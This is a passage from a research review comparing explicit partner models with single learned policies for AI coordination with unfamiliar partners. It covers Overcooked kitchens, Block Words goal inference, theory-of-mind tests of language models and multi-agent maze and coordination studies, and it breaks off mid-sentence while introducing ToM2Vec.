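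Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how people cope with this in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, using a game called Block Words. A player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word of three to eight letters, and an observer tries to guess the word before it is complete. The blocks in each of their 16 scenarios could spell between 145 and 807 English words.

After each move, their model uses the letters already stacked to propose a few likely completions, rather than starting with all of these words. It then uses inverse planning to test each new proposal against everything the player has done so far, and keeps only a few of the best. It divides each proposal's weight by the probability of having proposed it, so that a word doesn't gain weight just because it was likely to be proposed.

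The two stages correct each other. When the player puts I on top of N and K, the letters suggest the word "pink". If the player then puts T on top of P, the letters I, N and K still suggest "pink", but inverse planning rules it out because someone trying to spell it would not have covered the P.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the model's guesses with those of 100 people, each of whom saw half the scenarios. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, where two groups of people scored 0.44 with each other. The model scored 0.35 while tracking only two possible words at a time. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposals without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. The model matched people's guesses about as well as exact inference did, with a fraction of the computation.

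People and the model also tended to stick with the wrong word when the first few moves suggested it. Exact inference did not, because its candidates included the right word from the start.

Once its partner has passed the onions in the corridor, an agent of this kind could look at what lies ahead, propose "leave by the door", and test that goal against all six steps. The new goal would be favored over the onion goal by 96 to 1. Unlike "other", it would also let the agent predict the seventh step. But someone still has to give the agent a proposer that can generate goals involving doors. This was easy in Block Words because every goal was an English word, so a table of letter sequences was enough to suggest goals.

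### Hypotheses written as programs or by language models

Habits need a different kind of hypothesis from goals, and a short program can express one. If a cook uses the left pot on all eight trips, although the right one was free and closer on three of them, a goal model would keep treating those three trips as noise. Two programs could describe the cook's behaviour instead. One is "always use the left pot" and the other is "use the nearest free pot", and both allow a 5% chance of a slip. They predict the same choice on five trips. On each of the other three, the first program gives the cook's choice a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.05, so the evidence favours the first by 19³, or nearly 7,000 to 1.

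Researchers have used computers to generate hypotheses like these for some time. Albrecht and colleagues used artificial evolution to produce some of their types, which were small decision trees that chose an action based on the other player's last three moves. They rewarded trees both for earning points and for differing from the rest. Without the reward for being different, the trees became nearly identical, and the list of types covered very little behavior.

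Language models can supply a much wider range of suggestions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed using them to identify which sub-goals tend to go together, so that an agent that sees somebody boil a kettle considers whether they are making tea. The planner for building tasks in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), described earlier, uses a language model to generate the actions a person would plausibly take under each goal. The same year, Chirra and colleagues' coding agents wrote policies as readable programs that turn a history into an action, so another agent could use them as types.

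When a model generates the hypotheses, the designer still chooses the model, what input it gets, how many suggestions to keep, and how to weigh a long program against a short one. If a language model suggests only what people commonly want in a kitchen, the list will suit typical visitors but may have nothing suitable for an unusual one. The agent still needs an "other" hypothesis or a test to detect when no suggestion fits.

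### Asking the partner

When partners share a language, the agent can ask its partner where it is going. If people correctly name the station they are heading for 95% of the time, an answer shifts the odds by a factor of 19, about as much as watching one and a half steps in the corridor, and the agent can get it before the partner moves. An answer can also identify a hypothesis that behaviour alone cannot distinguish from others, such as that the partner wants onions and believes they are on the right.

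Whether a partner's answer can add a missing goal to the agent's list depends on how the agent words the question. A partner who is leaving can answer "Where are you going?" by mentioning the door, but can only respond to "Onions or dishes?" with one of two wrong answers or a refusal to choose. To use the answer "door", the agent must be able to link the word to something it can plan for, so the door must be on its map even if it isn't on its list of goals.

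Questions also take the partner's time, and many partners cannot answer. A driverless car from another manufacturer may have no channel for questions, and a person cannot always describe a habit such as preferring the left pot. An agent can decide when to ask by weighing the interruption against the expected gain from better actions, just as it would for any test of its partner. If its list is closed, however, it will expect little gain from asking when it most needs to, because it is already 99.94% confident.

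### A training population is also a list

A policy learned in advance doesn't need a written list of partner types, but the partners it trains with serve as the types, and how often it meets each one serves as the prior. The designer chooses both, usually without stating either as a belief about people.

In Fictitious Co-Play, for example, a third of the practice partners are untrained snapshots, which act more or less at random. Including them may be a sensible design choice, even though it would be an odd belief about the people who would later play the game. Like the "other" hypothesis, untrained partners keep the policy from relying too heavily on sensible behaviour. Duplicates in a population have the same effect as splitting a goal in two. If ten training runs happen to find the same convention and one run finds another, the first convention gets ten times the weight.

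Populations of training partners can also have gaps like the missing door. The Fictitious Co-Play agent that spoiled tomato soups with onions had never trained with a partner that avoided onions. Giving partners random extra rewards fills some of these gaps, but someone still has to choose which events can be rewarded, and that choice limits the partners' possible goals just as a goal language does.

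| Kind of list | What it leaves out | With a partner outside it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named goals | Whatever the designer did not think of | One wrong goal can become nearly certain | Anyone who can read the names |
| Types written as programs | Habits that no program describes | As above, or no type has any probability left | Anyone who can read the code |
| Goals proposed during play | Whatever the proposer would never suggest | The agent keeps the best of a poor set | Anyone, but only for goals already proposed |
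| Training population | Behaviour that no practice partner showed | Training has not determined the response | Researchers who have the partners and can run them |

A population of partners has an advantage in breadth because it can include behavior that a designer writing down goals might not think of. A large population can happen to include cooks who block doorways and beginners who put things down in strange places. A model trained on recordings of people can reproduce these behaviors because people do behave that way.

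Finding out what such a population lacks is much harder. Inspecting 96 networks does not reveal that none of them avoids onions. Researchers have to suspect the gap, build a partner with the missing behavior, and measure what happens. Filling the gap usually takes more training, whereas a designer can add a door to a list of goals in one line, provided that the planner can handle doors. Gaps are even harder to find for people who work with the finished agent, since they may have its policy but none of the partners it trained with.

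The two kinds of failure also differ in how predictable they are. Before the corridor agent meets anyone, a designer can calculate that it will assign the onion station a probability of 99.94% after a partner takes six steps to the left. If that is unacceptable, the designer can add a hypothesis or a test. A policy trained with partners who always stopped at one of the two stations might stand aside for someone walking to the door, or it might block the way. The designer can only find out which by testing the policy with a partner who walks past the stations.

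## Do explicit models coordinate better? The direct comparisons

In theory, a single policy with memory can coordinate as well as an agent with an explicit partner model if training finds the best policy. Only experiments can show how often training does this. The most useful experiments train both kinds of agent with the same partners, then test them with partners that neither has met.

### Choosing among specialist policies

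Ni and colleagues suspected that a single policy trained with many partners tends to become a static generalist, which plays much the same way with everyone and does reasonably well. Their alternative, theory-of-mind-based best-response selection, trains several specialist policies and chooses among them during the game.

In Overcooked, they first trained ten practice partners in self-play, each with its own random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate. They then measured how well these partners worked with one another:

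similarity of pairs A and B = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

If two pairs each score 200 with their original partners and 100 after swapping, their similarity is 0.5. A clustering algorithm uses these similarities to sort the partners into groups, and also determines the number of groups. In one kitchen, it sorted the ten partners into three groups. Ni and colleagues trained one specialist policy for each group.

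To recognise a new partner's group, the agent uses recurrent networks that predict the partner's intentions. There are 44 possible intentions, each describing what the partner will pick up, put down or deliver next, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. Each group has its own prediction network, and one general network learns from all the groups. During a game, every network receives the same history. The agent finds the group whose network's predictions best match the general network's, and uses that group's specialist.

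It measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If a group's network gives an intention probability p and the general network gives it q, the divergence is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the general network assigns a 90% chance to the partner fetching an onion. A group network that assigns 80% has a divergence of 0.04, and one that assigns 30% has a divergence of 1.03. The agent starts with a random specialist. At every step, it adds up each group's divergences over all intentions and all steps so far, and picks the group with the smallest total.

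### Results in the signalling game and in seven kitchens

Ni and colleagues first tried this in the signalling game, where Bob has to work out which number each of Alice's actions stands for. With a small pool of practice Alices, the single policy and the selection method scored about the same. As the pool grew, the selection method began to outscore the single policy, which adapted less and less.

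A larger pool helps the selection method because it covers more conventions. If each practice Alice picked one of the 24 conventions at random, five Alices would cover between four and five conventions on average, and 50 would cover about 21. The single policy has to learn all the conventions at once, and how to tell them apart. A Bob with memory can do this in principle, so the failure was in training.

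The Overcooked experiments used the five original kitchens and two others, and tested each agent with ten new partners. The selection method matched or beat the single policy in six of the seven kitchens when both cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it, though scores fell for every method in the second condition. The selection method also had the highest average in both conditions. Picking a practice partner's teammate at random did much worse.

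They then varied the pool from 5 to 75 practice partners in Counter Circuit, the hardest kitchen, and tested with 25 new partners. The selection method scored higher throughout and gained more from a larger pool, but the single policy also kept improving. The kitchen results thus support a milder claim than the signalling game does, namely that a generalist benefits less from varied practice partners than a set of specialists does, but still benefits.

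*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) offers some independent support for the idea that single policies adapt poorly. It tested transformers, the type of network behind language models, with four families of rule-based teammates. The networks did not learn to adapt over repeated games, even when their input included the teammate's actions. The paper attributes this to the networks' limited ability to extract information about a partner, and suggests adding a component that infers what the partner is like. But Mon-Williams and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks that did adapt, so training often produces a static generalist but does not have to.

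### Intentions, or just recognisable habits?

Ni and colleagues tested whether their method succeeds by understanding what partners intend, as its name suggests, by changing what the networks predict. One version used 11 intentions, which did not distinguish between, for example, two different pots, and another used 6. A third predicted the partner's six raw actions, such as stepping left, instead of intentions.

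All four versions had similar average scores over the seven kitchens, so the agent keeps most of the benefit even when it predicts only raw actions. Predicting intentions worked somewhat better than predicting raw actions. Longer lists of intentions also worked somewhat better than shorter ones, because coarse labels can make two different strategies look alike.

Even the full list of 44 describes behaviour more than minds. To train the networks, Ni and colleagues labelled each moment of a game with whatever the partner next picked up, put down or delivered. This assumes that partners never change their minds on the way or press the wrong button. The labels also leave out beliefs, so the agent could not represent a partner who goes to the wrong place because they don't know someone has moved the onions.

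Other changes mattered more. Scores fell when the agent chose a specialist at random or reconsidered its choice less often, and when Ni and colleagues removed the grouping of partners. Using anywhere from two to five groups made little difference. A rival method that selects specialists by a Bayesian update picked the same action as the partner's original teammate more often than Ni and colleagues' method did, but scored lower on average. Having suitable specialists and some workable way to choose among them seems to account for most of the gain. Similarly, in the mixed pairings with Bayesian Delegation, being able to represent a shared job saved more time than updating beliefs did.

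The version that predicts raw actions still has a theory of mind in the engineer's sense. Its success supports treating partners as types, but provides little evidence about whether an agent should reason about goals.

The general prediction network complicates the case against single networks. It trained on all the groups together, and the selection method can work only if the network's predictions change with the partner. So one network did learn to tell the partners apart when trained to predict them. The single policy had to learn this from the team's reward, which is a much weaker signal.

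### The specialists had more practice

Ni and colleagues report training each best-response policy for 40 million time steps. A single policy trained with ten partners would get about 4 million steps with each, while a specialist would get about 12 million with each of its partners if there were three groups of similar size. The three specialists would also have taken 3 to 6 hours of processor time in total, plus 1 to 3 hours for the prediction networks, compared with 1 to 2 hours for the single policy.

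More practice might not help a policy that has settled into a static habit, but the experiment cannot rule out that it would. The agents may also have differed in memory. Ni and colleagues specify recurrent networks for predicting intentions, but do not say whether the single policy had one. A policy without memory would almost inevitably be a generalist.

The test also gave both agents an advantage, because its partners came from the same procedure as the practice partners, with new random bonuses. The experiment therefore measures adaptation to new partners of a familiar kind. The error bars reflect variation between evaluation seeds, so they don't show how much the scores would change if Ni and colleagues retrained both agents.

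### Strategies without names

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an explicit partner model that does not represent intentions. Like GAMMA, it encodes recordings of play as short lists of numbers from which it can generate simulated partners. Li and colleagues sort these lists into clusters and treat each cluster as a strategy. They then train one policy with partners from every cluster. The policy receives the partner's cluster as an input, which raises or lowers the probability that it takes each action.

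With a new partner, the agent keeps a weight for each of K strategies and updates it in two stages:

- new weight ∝ old weight × (probability the strategy gave to the partner's action)^η
- final weight = (1 − α) × new weight + α/K

If η = 1, the first stage is Bayes' rule. The second stage is equivalent to assuming that the partner redraws its strategy at random with probability α at each step. This keeps every weight above zero, so the agent can quickly revise its estimate of the partner's strategy. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without the second stage kept assuming the old partner's strategy and scored lower in the second half.

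A longer version of the work, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, compares this agent with two single policies, one trained with partners generated by GAMMA and the other with the original population. The researchers repeated the comparison with three kinds of population and tested every agent with the same 12 new partners, each with its own preferences. The kitchens had two recipes and time limits on orders. The table averages the scores over the three populations.

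| Kitchen | Explicit strategies | Single policy, generated partners | Single policy, original population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 758 | 624 | 445 |
| Hallway | 640 | 542 | 420 |
| Ring | 604 | 384 | 422 |
| Forced Coordination | 42 | 39 | 62 |

The explicit model won clearly in three kitchens. In Forced Coordination, however, each cook has a fixed job, so an agent gains little from working out what kind of partner it has. The simplest single policy scored highest there with all three populations. The researchers suggest that the other two agents learned the task itself less well because they spent much of their training with unhelpful generated partners.

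The average for Ring hides how much the simplest policy's score depended on its practice partners. It scored 289 and 336 with two of the populations, but 640 with the third, whose members had preferences much like those of the test partners. The explicit model scored 648 with that third population, so in Ring, suitable practice partners helped the simplest policy about as much as a partner model would have. In Open, with the same population, the simplest policy scored only 470, while the explicit model scored 842.

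The size of the advantage also depends on how well the researchers trained the single policy. In the shorter version of the work, the explicit model averaged 431 over the four kitchens and the simplest policy averaged 195, a ratio of 2.2. In the longer version, which used populations of different sizes, the averages were 511 and 337, a ratio of 1.5. The single policy's score in Ring rose from 90 to 422.

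The same team recruited 119 people online. Each played a four-minute round with each of the three agents, in Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination. The agents slowed down to roughly human speed. Teams with the explicit-model agent scored significantly higher than teams with either single-policy agent. People also rated the explicit-model agent as more fluent and trustworthy than the agent with the simplest policy. This is the strongest evidence so far that an explicit partner model helps agents coordinate with people, although the agents also differed in their practice partners.

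### Adding beliefs to a trained policy

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, came closer to changing only the partner model. Their cooks make burritos and can see only a seven-by-seven window around themselves, so the partner is often out of sight. They added a second recurrent network to a recurrent policy. The second network estimates where the partner is and what it will do, and the policy receives these estimates along with its usual input.

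They tried this with practice partners from a GAMMA-style generator and from an improved generator that learned from what both cooks could see. The table gives average rewards in the Open kitchen.

| Beliefs about the partner | Ordinary generator | Improved generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 163 | 182 |
| Next actions only | – | 211 |
| Location only | – | 213 |
| Both | 183 | 249 |

The beliefs added 67 points with the improved generator and 20 with the ordinary one, the latter within the margin of error. A partner model seems to help more when the practice partners are good enough to learn from.

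Estimating the partner's location, which is not a mental state, helped as much as predicting its actions. As in Ni and colleagues' experiment, the useful information was fairly simple. The belief network also learned from records of partners' actual locations and actions, so the agent with beliefs gained a training signal as well as a separate place to store its estimates.

Yang and colleagues then blanked out the estimates during play. The agent's scores fell, most of all with the partners who spent the longest out of view. This confirms that the policy relied on the estimates, but it does not show how well a policy trained without them would have done, because a policy that has learned to rely on an input may perform badly when that input is removed.

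In a study with 66 people, teams scored highest with this agent, and people ranked it first more often than the agents trained by GAMMA and GOAT. But in the burrito version of Forced Coordination, its lead over several policies without such beliefs was too small to be meaningful.

### Whether Overcooked tests adaptation at all

All these comparisons used mostly cooking games, where a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has adapted to its partner. Gessler and colleagues illustrate the problem with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights up a number. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so Bob can guess correctly without agreeing on a button with Alice or learning which one she prefers.

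Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had only seen the lights that his own Alice used. A Bob who practised with an Alice pressing buttons at random saw all the lights, so he got a perfect score with everyone without learning anything about individual partners.

Varying the starting positions had much the same effect in the original Overcooked kitchens. Training several specialists or practising with generated partners also exposes agents to more situations, which could explain some of these methods' advantage in those kitchens.

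OvercookedV2 has three kinds of kitchen in which exposure is not enough. In all of them, only one of the two cooks can see the current recipe. In the grounded kitchens, the informed cook can give up some reward to press a button that reveals the recipe. The test-time kitchens have no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct and can use that feedback to develop a code. The demonstration kitchens have neither the button nor the feedback, so the uninformed cook has to learn the recipe from which ingredients its partner uses.

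The table gives average cross-play scores. The first three columns are Gessler and colleagues' 2025 results, and the last is from the coding agents that Chirra and colleagues tested.

| Kitchen | Varied starting positions | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −17 | 4 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | −16 | −9 | 6 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | −55 | −3 | 6 | 172 |
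| Test-time, wide | −12 | −11 | 23 | 218 |
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 47 | 1 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 60 | 62 | 13 | 203 |

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the field needed new methods that adapt during play. The programs do this, and they combine the two approaches. Each program is a policy fixed before the encounter, with no language model running during the game, but its code contains explicit partner models. Some programs predict how a partner will respond, signal which convention they will use, detect when the partner departs from it and switch to another. Claude Fable 5.1 also built alternative partners to test its draft policies against.

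The explicit-model agents built by Ni, Li, Yang and their colleagues have not been tested against single policies in these kitchens, which would test adaptation much better than the original five.

### Artificial partners and people

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined the kitchens and partners that researchers use for testing. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, all the training methods scored about the same, and plain self-play did well. Differences between methods were clearer in kitchens where the cooks share equipment or pass ingredients in both directions, and in kitchens with several recipes. A larger training population made an obvious difference only in the kitchens with several recipes. Two of the seven kitchens in Ni and colleagues' main comparison are therefore poor tests for comparing methods.

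Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their scores with humans and with three kinds of artificial partner, to find out which kind best stands in for humans. A rank correlation of 1 means that the artificial partners put the methods in the same order as humans did.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained in self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Networks that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
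| Agents with varied preferences, chosen by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so small differences in correlation mean little. But in Counter Circuit, the method that ranked first with self-play partners came fourth with people, and the one that ranked fourth came first. That disagreement is too large to dismiss in this way.

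ZSC-Eval chooses test partners that require different responses. Two cooks may behave quite differently and still need the same help, so an agent can do well with both without telling them apart. Wang and colleagues therefore train a best response to each candidate partner and select a set of partners whose best responses vary. Such a set should be much harder for a static generalist than one whose members only move differently.

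They also score an agent by dividing its reward by what the best response earns with the same partner. An agent that earns 60 of a possible 80 with a beginner scores 0.75. If it earns 100 of a possible 200 with an expert, it scores only 0.5, even though its reward is higher. By this measure, existing methods did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones, and larger populations helped less. Their practice partners seem to have included too few different kinds of expert.

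These test partners still act on preferences that a designer wrote down, such as liking to handle plates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these preferences may not represent those of the partners an agent will meet in practice.

### Designing a fair comparison

The single policy should get as much total training as the system it is compared with. If three specialists each practise for 40 million steps, the single policy should practise for 120 million, plus extra computing time to match what the prediction networks used. It should also have a memory that lasts the whole game and about as many parameters as all the specialist and prediction networks combined.

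Both agents should also start with the same knowledge. A designer who labels 44 intentions tells the explicit agent which events in a kitchen matter. The single policy could receive the same labels during training as an extra prediction task. If it then caught up with the explicit agent, the benefit would have come from the labels. Otherwise, the case for keeping the partner model separate would be stronger.

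Equal knowledge is harder to ensure when language models write the agents' programs, because their training data may include descriptions of the benchmark. Chirra and colleagues questioned four models about OvercookedV2. Both Claude models could name all six kitchens, but none of the four models could reconstruct one exactly. GPT-6 Astra could not name any, yet its programs had higher cross-play scores than every trained method in Gessler and colleagues' study. The coding agents also did well in two newly designed kitchens, where the scores of ordinary self-play agents fell from 90 to 31 and from 80 to 36 when they changed partners. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but general knowledge about kitchens and cooperation could still give the coding agents an advantage over a network that starts without it.

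Researchers should test agents with partners that differ from the practice partners to varying degrees: new members of the same family, partners produced by another method, and people. Testing at one degree of difference is not enough, because in Ring the explicit model led the single policy by more than 300 points with one training population and by 8 with another. At each degree, researchers should check that the partners call for different responses, and repeat the training several times.

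Researchers could also separate the effect of specialised training from that of inference by telling each agent which group its partner belongs to. If the specialists still beat a single policy that has this information, their lead comes from specialised training. If the two score the same, the single policy's weakness is in recognising its partner. Researchers could then measure how much inferring intentions adds by using the same set of specialists and comparing selection based on the partner's raw actions with selection based on its intentions. Ni and colleagues' results suggest that inferring intentions adds little in the original kitchens, but it could add more in tasks where partners hold mistaken beliefs or where the same action can serve several goals.

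## Whether language-model agents need an explicit partner model

The agents described so far needed a designer to supply a list of goals, a set of types or a population of practice partners. A language model has already learned much of this knowledge from human writing, including what people tend to want and how they go about getting it, so it can suggest goals that no designer listed. It can also ask a partner what the partner is doing and explain its own actions.

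Language-model agents may also work with unfamiliar partners more often than cooking robots do. A company's purchasing agent might deal with a supplier's agent that another firm built on a different model, with different information and tools. *The Collaboration Gap* argues that no fixed protocol can cover every such encounter, and that nobody could force independent developers to follow one.

In most deployments, a language model is a policy learned in advance. Its weights stay fixed during the encounter, and the text of the interaction so far serves as its memory. A designer can add an explicit partner model by having the agent write down a hypothesis about its partner and plan from it. Researchers disagree about whether this helps. Some think language models can already model their partners. Others think the models have the necessary knowledge but use it only when a prompt or a surrounding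 program (a scaffold) makes them. Still others think developers have to train the ability in.

If telling an agent to consider its partner changes nothing, the agent may already be doing so, or it may be unable to. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by telling the agent what its partner intends. An agent that had already inferred the intention would gain little from being told.

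### Answering questions about a partner and acting on the answers

Much of the evidence that language models already have theory of mind comes from psychological tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on questions about false beliefs and outperformed them on irony. In another study, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could fail after small changes to a familiar story, such as making a bag transparent so that a person can see what is inside and won't be misled about its contents. This error may come more from misunderstanding transparent bags than from misunderstanding minds, since a model trained only on text has never seen one.

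Even a perfect score on such tests would not show that an agent can coordinate. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. People who can predict a partner normally use the prediction when they act, so psychologists can test only the literal ability and assume the functional one is present too. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption is unsafe for language models. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the difference between the reward for the best response and the reward the agent receives.

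They demonstrated the difference with 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so an agent that always plays the winning move has no regret, and one that picks its moves at random has an average regret of 1 point per round. The researchers asked each model for its own move in one prompt and for the opponent's next move in another. They then calculated how much regret the model would have had if it had played the move that beats its prediction.

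| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had used its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner with a lookup table | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Llama-2 70B predicted its opponent almost perfectly but played little better than at random. The chat version, which had further training to follow instructions, predicted slightly worse and played slightly better. These models are now several generations old, and a current model that still failed at this game would be surprising. However, researchers still distinguish between knowing and doing. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, treat the gap between the two as a current criticism. The benchmark *DialToM* (2026) tests separately whether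 a model can infer speakers' mental states and whether it can use them to forecast where a conversation will go.

The models in Zhang and Sarkar's games had the opposite weakness. They could usually respond to an opponent's depth of reasoning but often failed to infer it. An agent can therefore fail because it misjudges its partner or because it ignores a correct judgement, and these failures need different remedies. Riemer and colleagues point out that the remedy doesn't have to be an explicit partner model.

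### Agents that succeed alone and fail in pairs

*The Collaboration Gap* tested whether 32 language models could cooperate without an agreed way of communicating. Two agents had to solve a maze on a six-by-six grid, drawn in text symbols. Each received a copy with about half the cells hidden, and together the copies showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move before making it, and could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns. Another language model then extracted the route from the conversation.

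Each model also attempted the mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. About half the models solved nearly every maze with the full map, and about a third did noticeably worse with the half-maps. Almost all of them did worse still when they worked with a copy of themselves. The table shows how far these pairs got (1 means reaching the goal and 0.5 means getting halfway) and how many mazes they solved.

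| Model, paired with itself | Average progress | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Some low scores have other causes. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the grading could not handle, and GPT-5's few failures also came from the grading. On mazes of up to ten by ten cells, GPT-5, the best collaborator of 2025, scored almost as well in a pair as alone, while the other strong models tested there scored considerably worse in pairs. The drop was especially large in small distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones.

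Many pairs failed because they never established what their words referred to. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the other read them as column and row, despite their identical training. The start and goal coordinates were the same in either order, so neither agent noticed the mismatch at first.

The o3 model usually avoided this problem in its first message. It defined a coordinate system, gave the pair's starting position, asked for the cells it could not see and proposed what to do next. GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the map symbols meant. Together, the two models averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the second case, o3 became a worse collaborator by adapting to its partner: it partly copied GPT-4.1 mini's vaguer style and planned only a few moves ahead.

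One opening message from o3 also substantially improved games that two weaker agents then finished by themselves. The longer the weaker agents had already been talking when o3 joined, the less it helped. Across 53 pairings, agents did better the more thoroughly they agreed on the start and goal, exchanged their maps and combined them (a correlation of 0.69). Planning a long route helped only pairs that had done some of this. These are correlations, but they held after the researchers controlled for model strength.

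None of this requires the agent to work out what kind of partner it has. A message that defines a coordinate system is useful to almost any partner, so a fixed policy could include it. But an agent does need to track its partner when a misunderstanding still occurs. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a legal move. Grok 3 mini recognised that its partner was confused, went over the shared map again and asked whether they now agreed, and the pair continued.

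### Coordinating without talking

When two agents cannot talk, each has to guess which option the other will find obvious. In the ten-lever game, if one of the nine identical levers were red, two strangers might both pull it, although it pays no more than the other eight. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point, because it stands out to everyone for reasons other than its payoff.

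*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with about 50 people in Amsterdam and 50 in Nottingham who had answered coordination questions in an earlier study. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, and players scored only if they chose the same option as an unseen partner. Most people chose money, and two people picked at random would have matched 87% of the time. The models tended to choose chocolate, and two of their answers would have matched 54% of the time.

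The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and worse on the Nottingham ones. Giving OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models more time to reason didn't help. The larger one often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option in the list, which was no use for matching a partner because the researchers had shuffled the order. When asked to choose among several years, some models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number, while people guessing a partner's choice mostly picked 2000.

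Telling the model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham, or both from Amsterdam, helped the models match or beat the human scores in both cities. On a question about times of the week, the models had split between two answers without this prompt, but with it nearly all chose Saturday night, as people did. Two general hints, to choose the most distinctive option or to check for four kinds of distinctiveness, had little effect overall.

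Aharon and colleagues attribute this improvement to culture, but the new prompt also described the partner as a person from the same city, whereas the original described it as another language model. A model can reasonably predict that a machine and a person will choose differently. The result suggests that a prompt helps when it gives the agent new information about its partner, and that only telling the agent to think harder does little.

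Combining people's choices with those of the larger GPT-oss model still produced lower scores than people's choices alone. On a scale where random choices score about 1, people in Nottingham averaged 2.18, and adding the model's choices lowered the score by 0.87. Naming the city reduced that loss to 0.49. In Amsterdam, where people scored 1.85, it reduced the loss from 0.54 to 0.09. Agents that coordinate well with each other may therefore still make poor partners for people, as the Hanabi agents did.

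### Scaffolds that test their own guesses

Besides reminding an agent that it has a partner, a scaffold can have it use the partner's messages to choose a task. In *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a robot that joins an unfamiliar team proposes several tidying jobs, ranks them, and checks each in turn against its teammates' messages until one seems feasible. The robot doesn't test any theory about how its teammates behave.

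Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that does. It works through a repeating cycle:

1. A language model reads a record of past events and proposes a hypothesis about the other player's strategy, such as "always plays rock". It also sees its five best earlier hypotheses, so that it can improve on them.
2. For each hypothesis, the model predicts what the other player will do next.
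3. The agent compares the predictions with what happens and updates each hypothesis's score.
4. The model writes a plan based on the best hypothesis and divides it into steps, which an ordinary program carries out.

The scoring rule is

new score = old score + 0.3 × (result − old score)

where the result is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent treats a hypothesis as validated once its score reaches 0.7. If the score starts at 0, correct predictions raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so validation takes four in a row. One mistake reduces even a perfect score of 1 to 0.4, and the agent stops relying on that hypothesis until it has made two more correct predictions. If no hypothesis is validated, the agent uses the newest one.

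This lets the agent respond quickly when a partner changes strategy, but it works best with predictable partners. A hypothesis that is right with probability p scores an average of 2p − 1 in the long run, so it has to be right 85% of the time to average 0.7. If a cook uses the left pot 70% of the time, no hypothesis about which pot the cook will use stays validated for long, because even the best prediction averages only 0.4. A Bayesian agent could settle on "70% left" and plan for both possibilities.

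Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from four games, including cooperative cooking, with partners and opponents that followed various fixed or adaptive policies. It outscored other language-model agents in most scenarios of every game. It also outscored agents trained by reinforcement learning in three of the four games, although some of those agents had trained for a billion steps or more. When they removed parts of the scaffold, the researchers found that scoring and revising hypotheses mattered most in complex scenarios. Language models can easily propose plausible hypotheses about a partner, and the benefit came largely from checking them.

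The scaffold also addresses the failure that Riemer and colleagues found, because it gives the model the hypothesis when the model plans. The agent makes up to eight calls to the language model each time it reconsiders its partner, but only two once a hypothesis is validated. Designers no longer have to list strategies, but they still choose which aspect of behaviour the agent predicts.

### Training an agent to predict its partner's reasoning

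Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2Vec*, trained the ability into the model's weights. Their method uses the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers (vectors) that it computes for each piece of text before choosing the next. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, take the roles of agent and partner:

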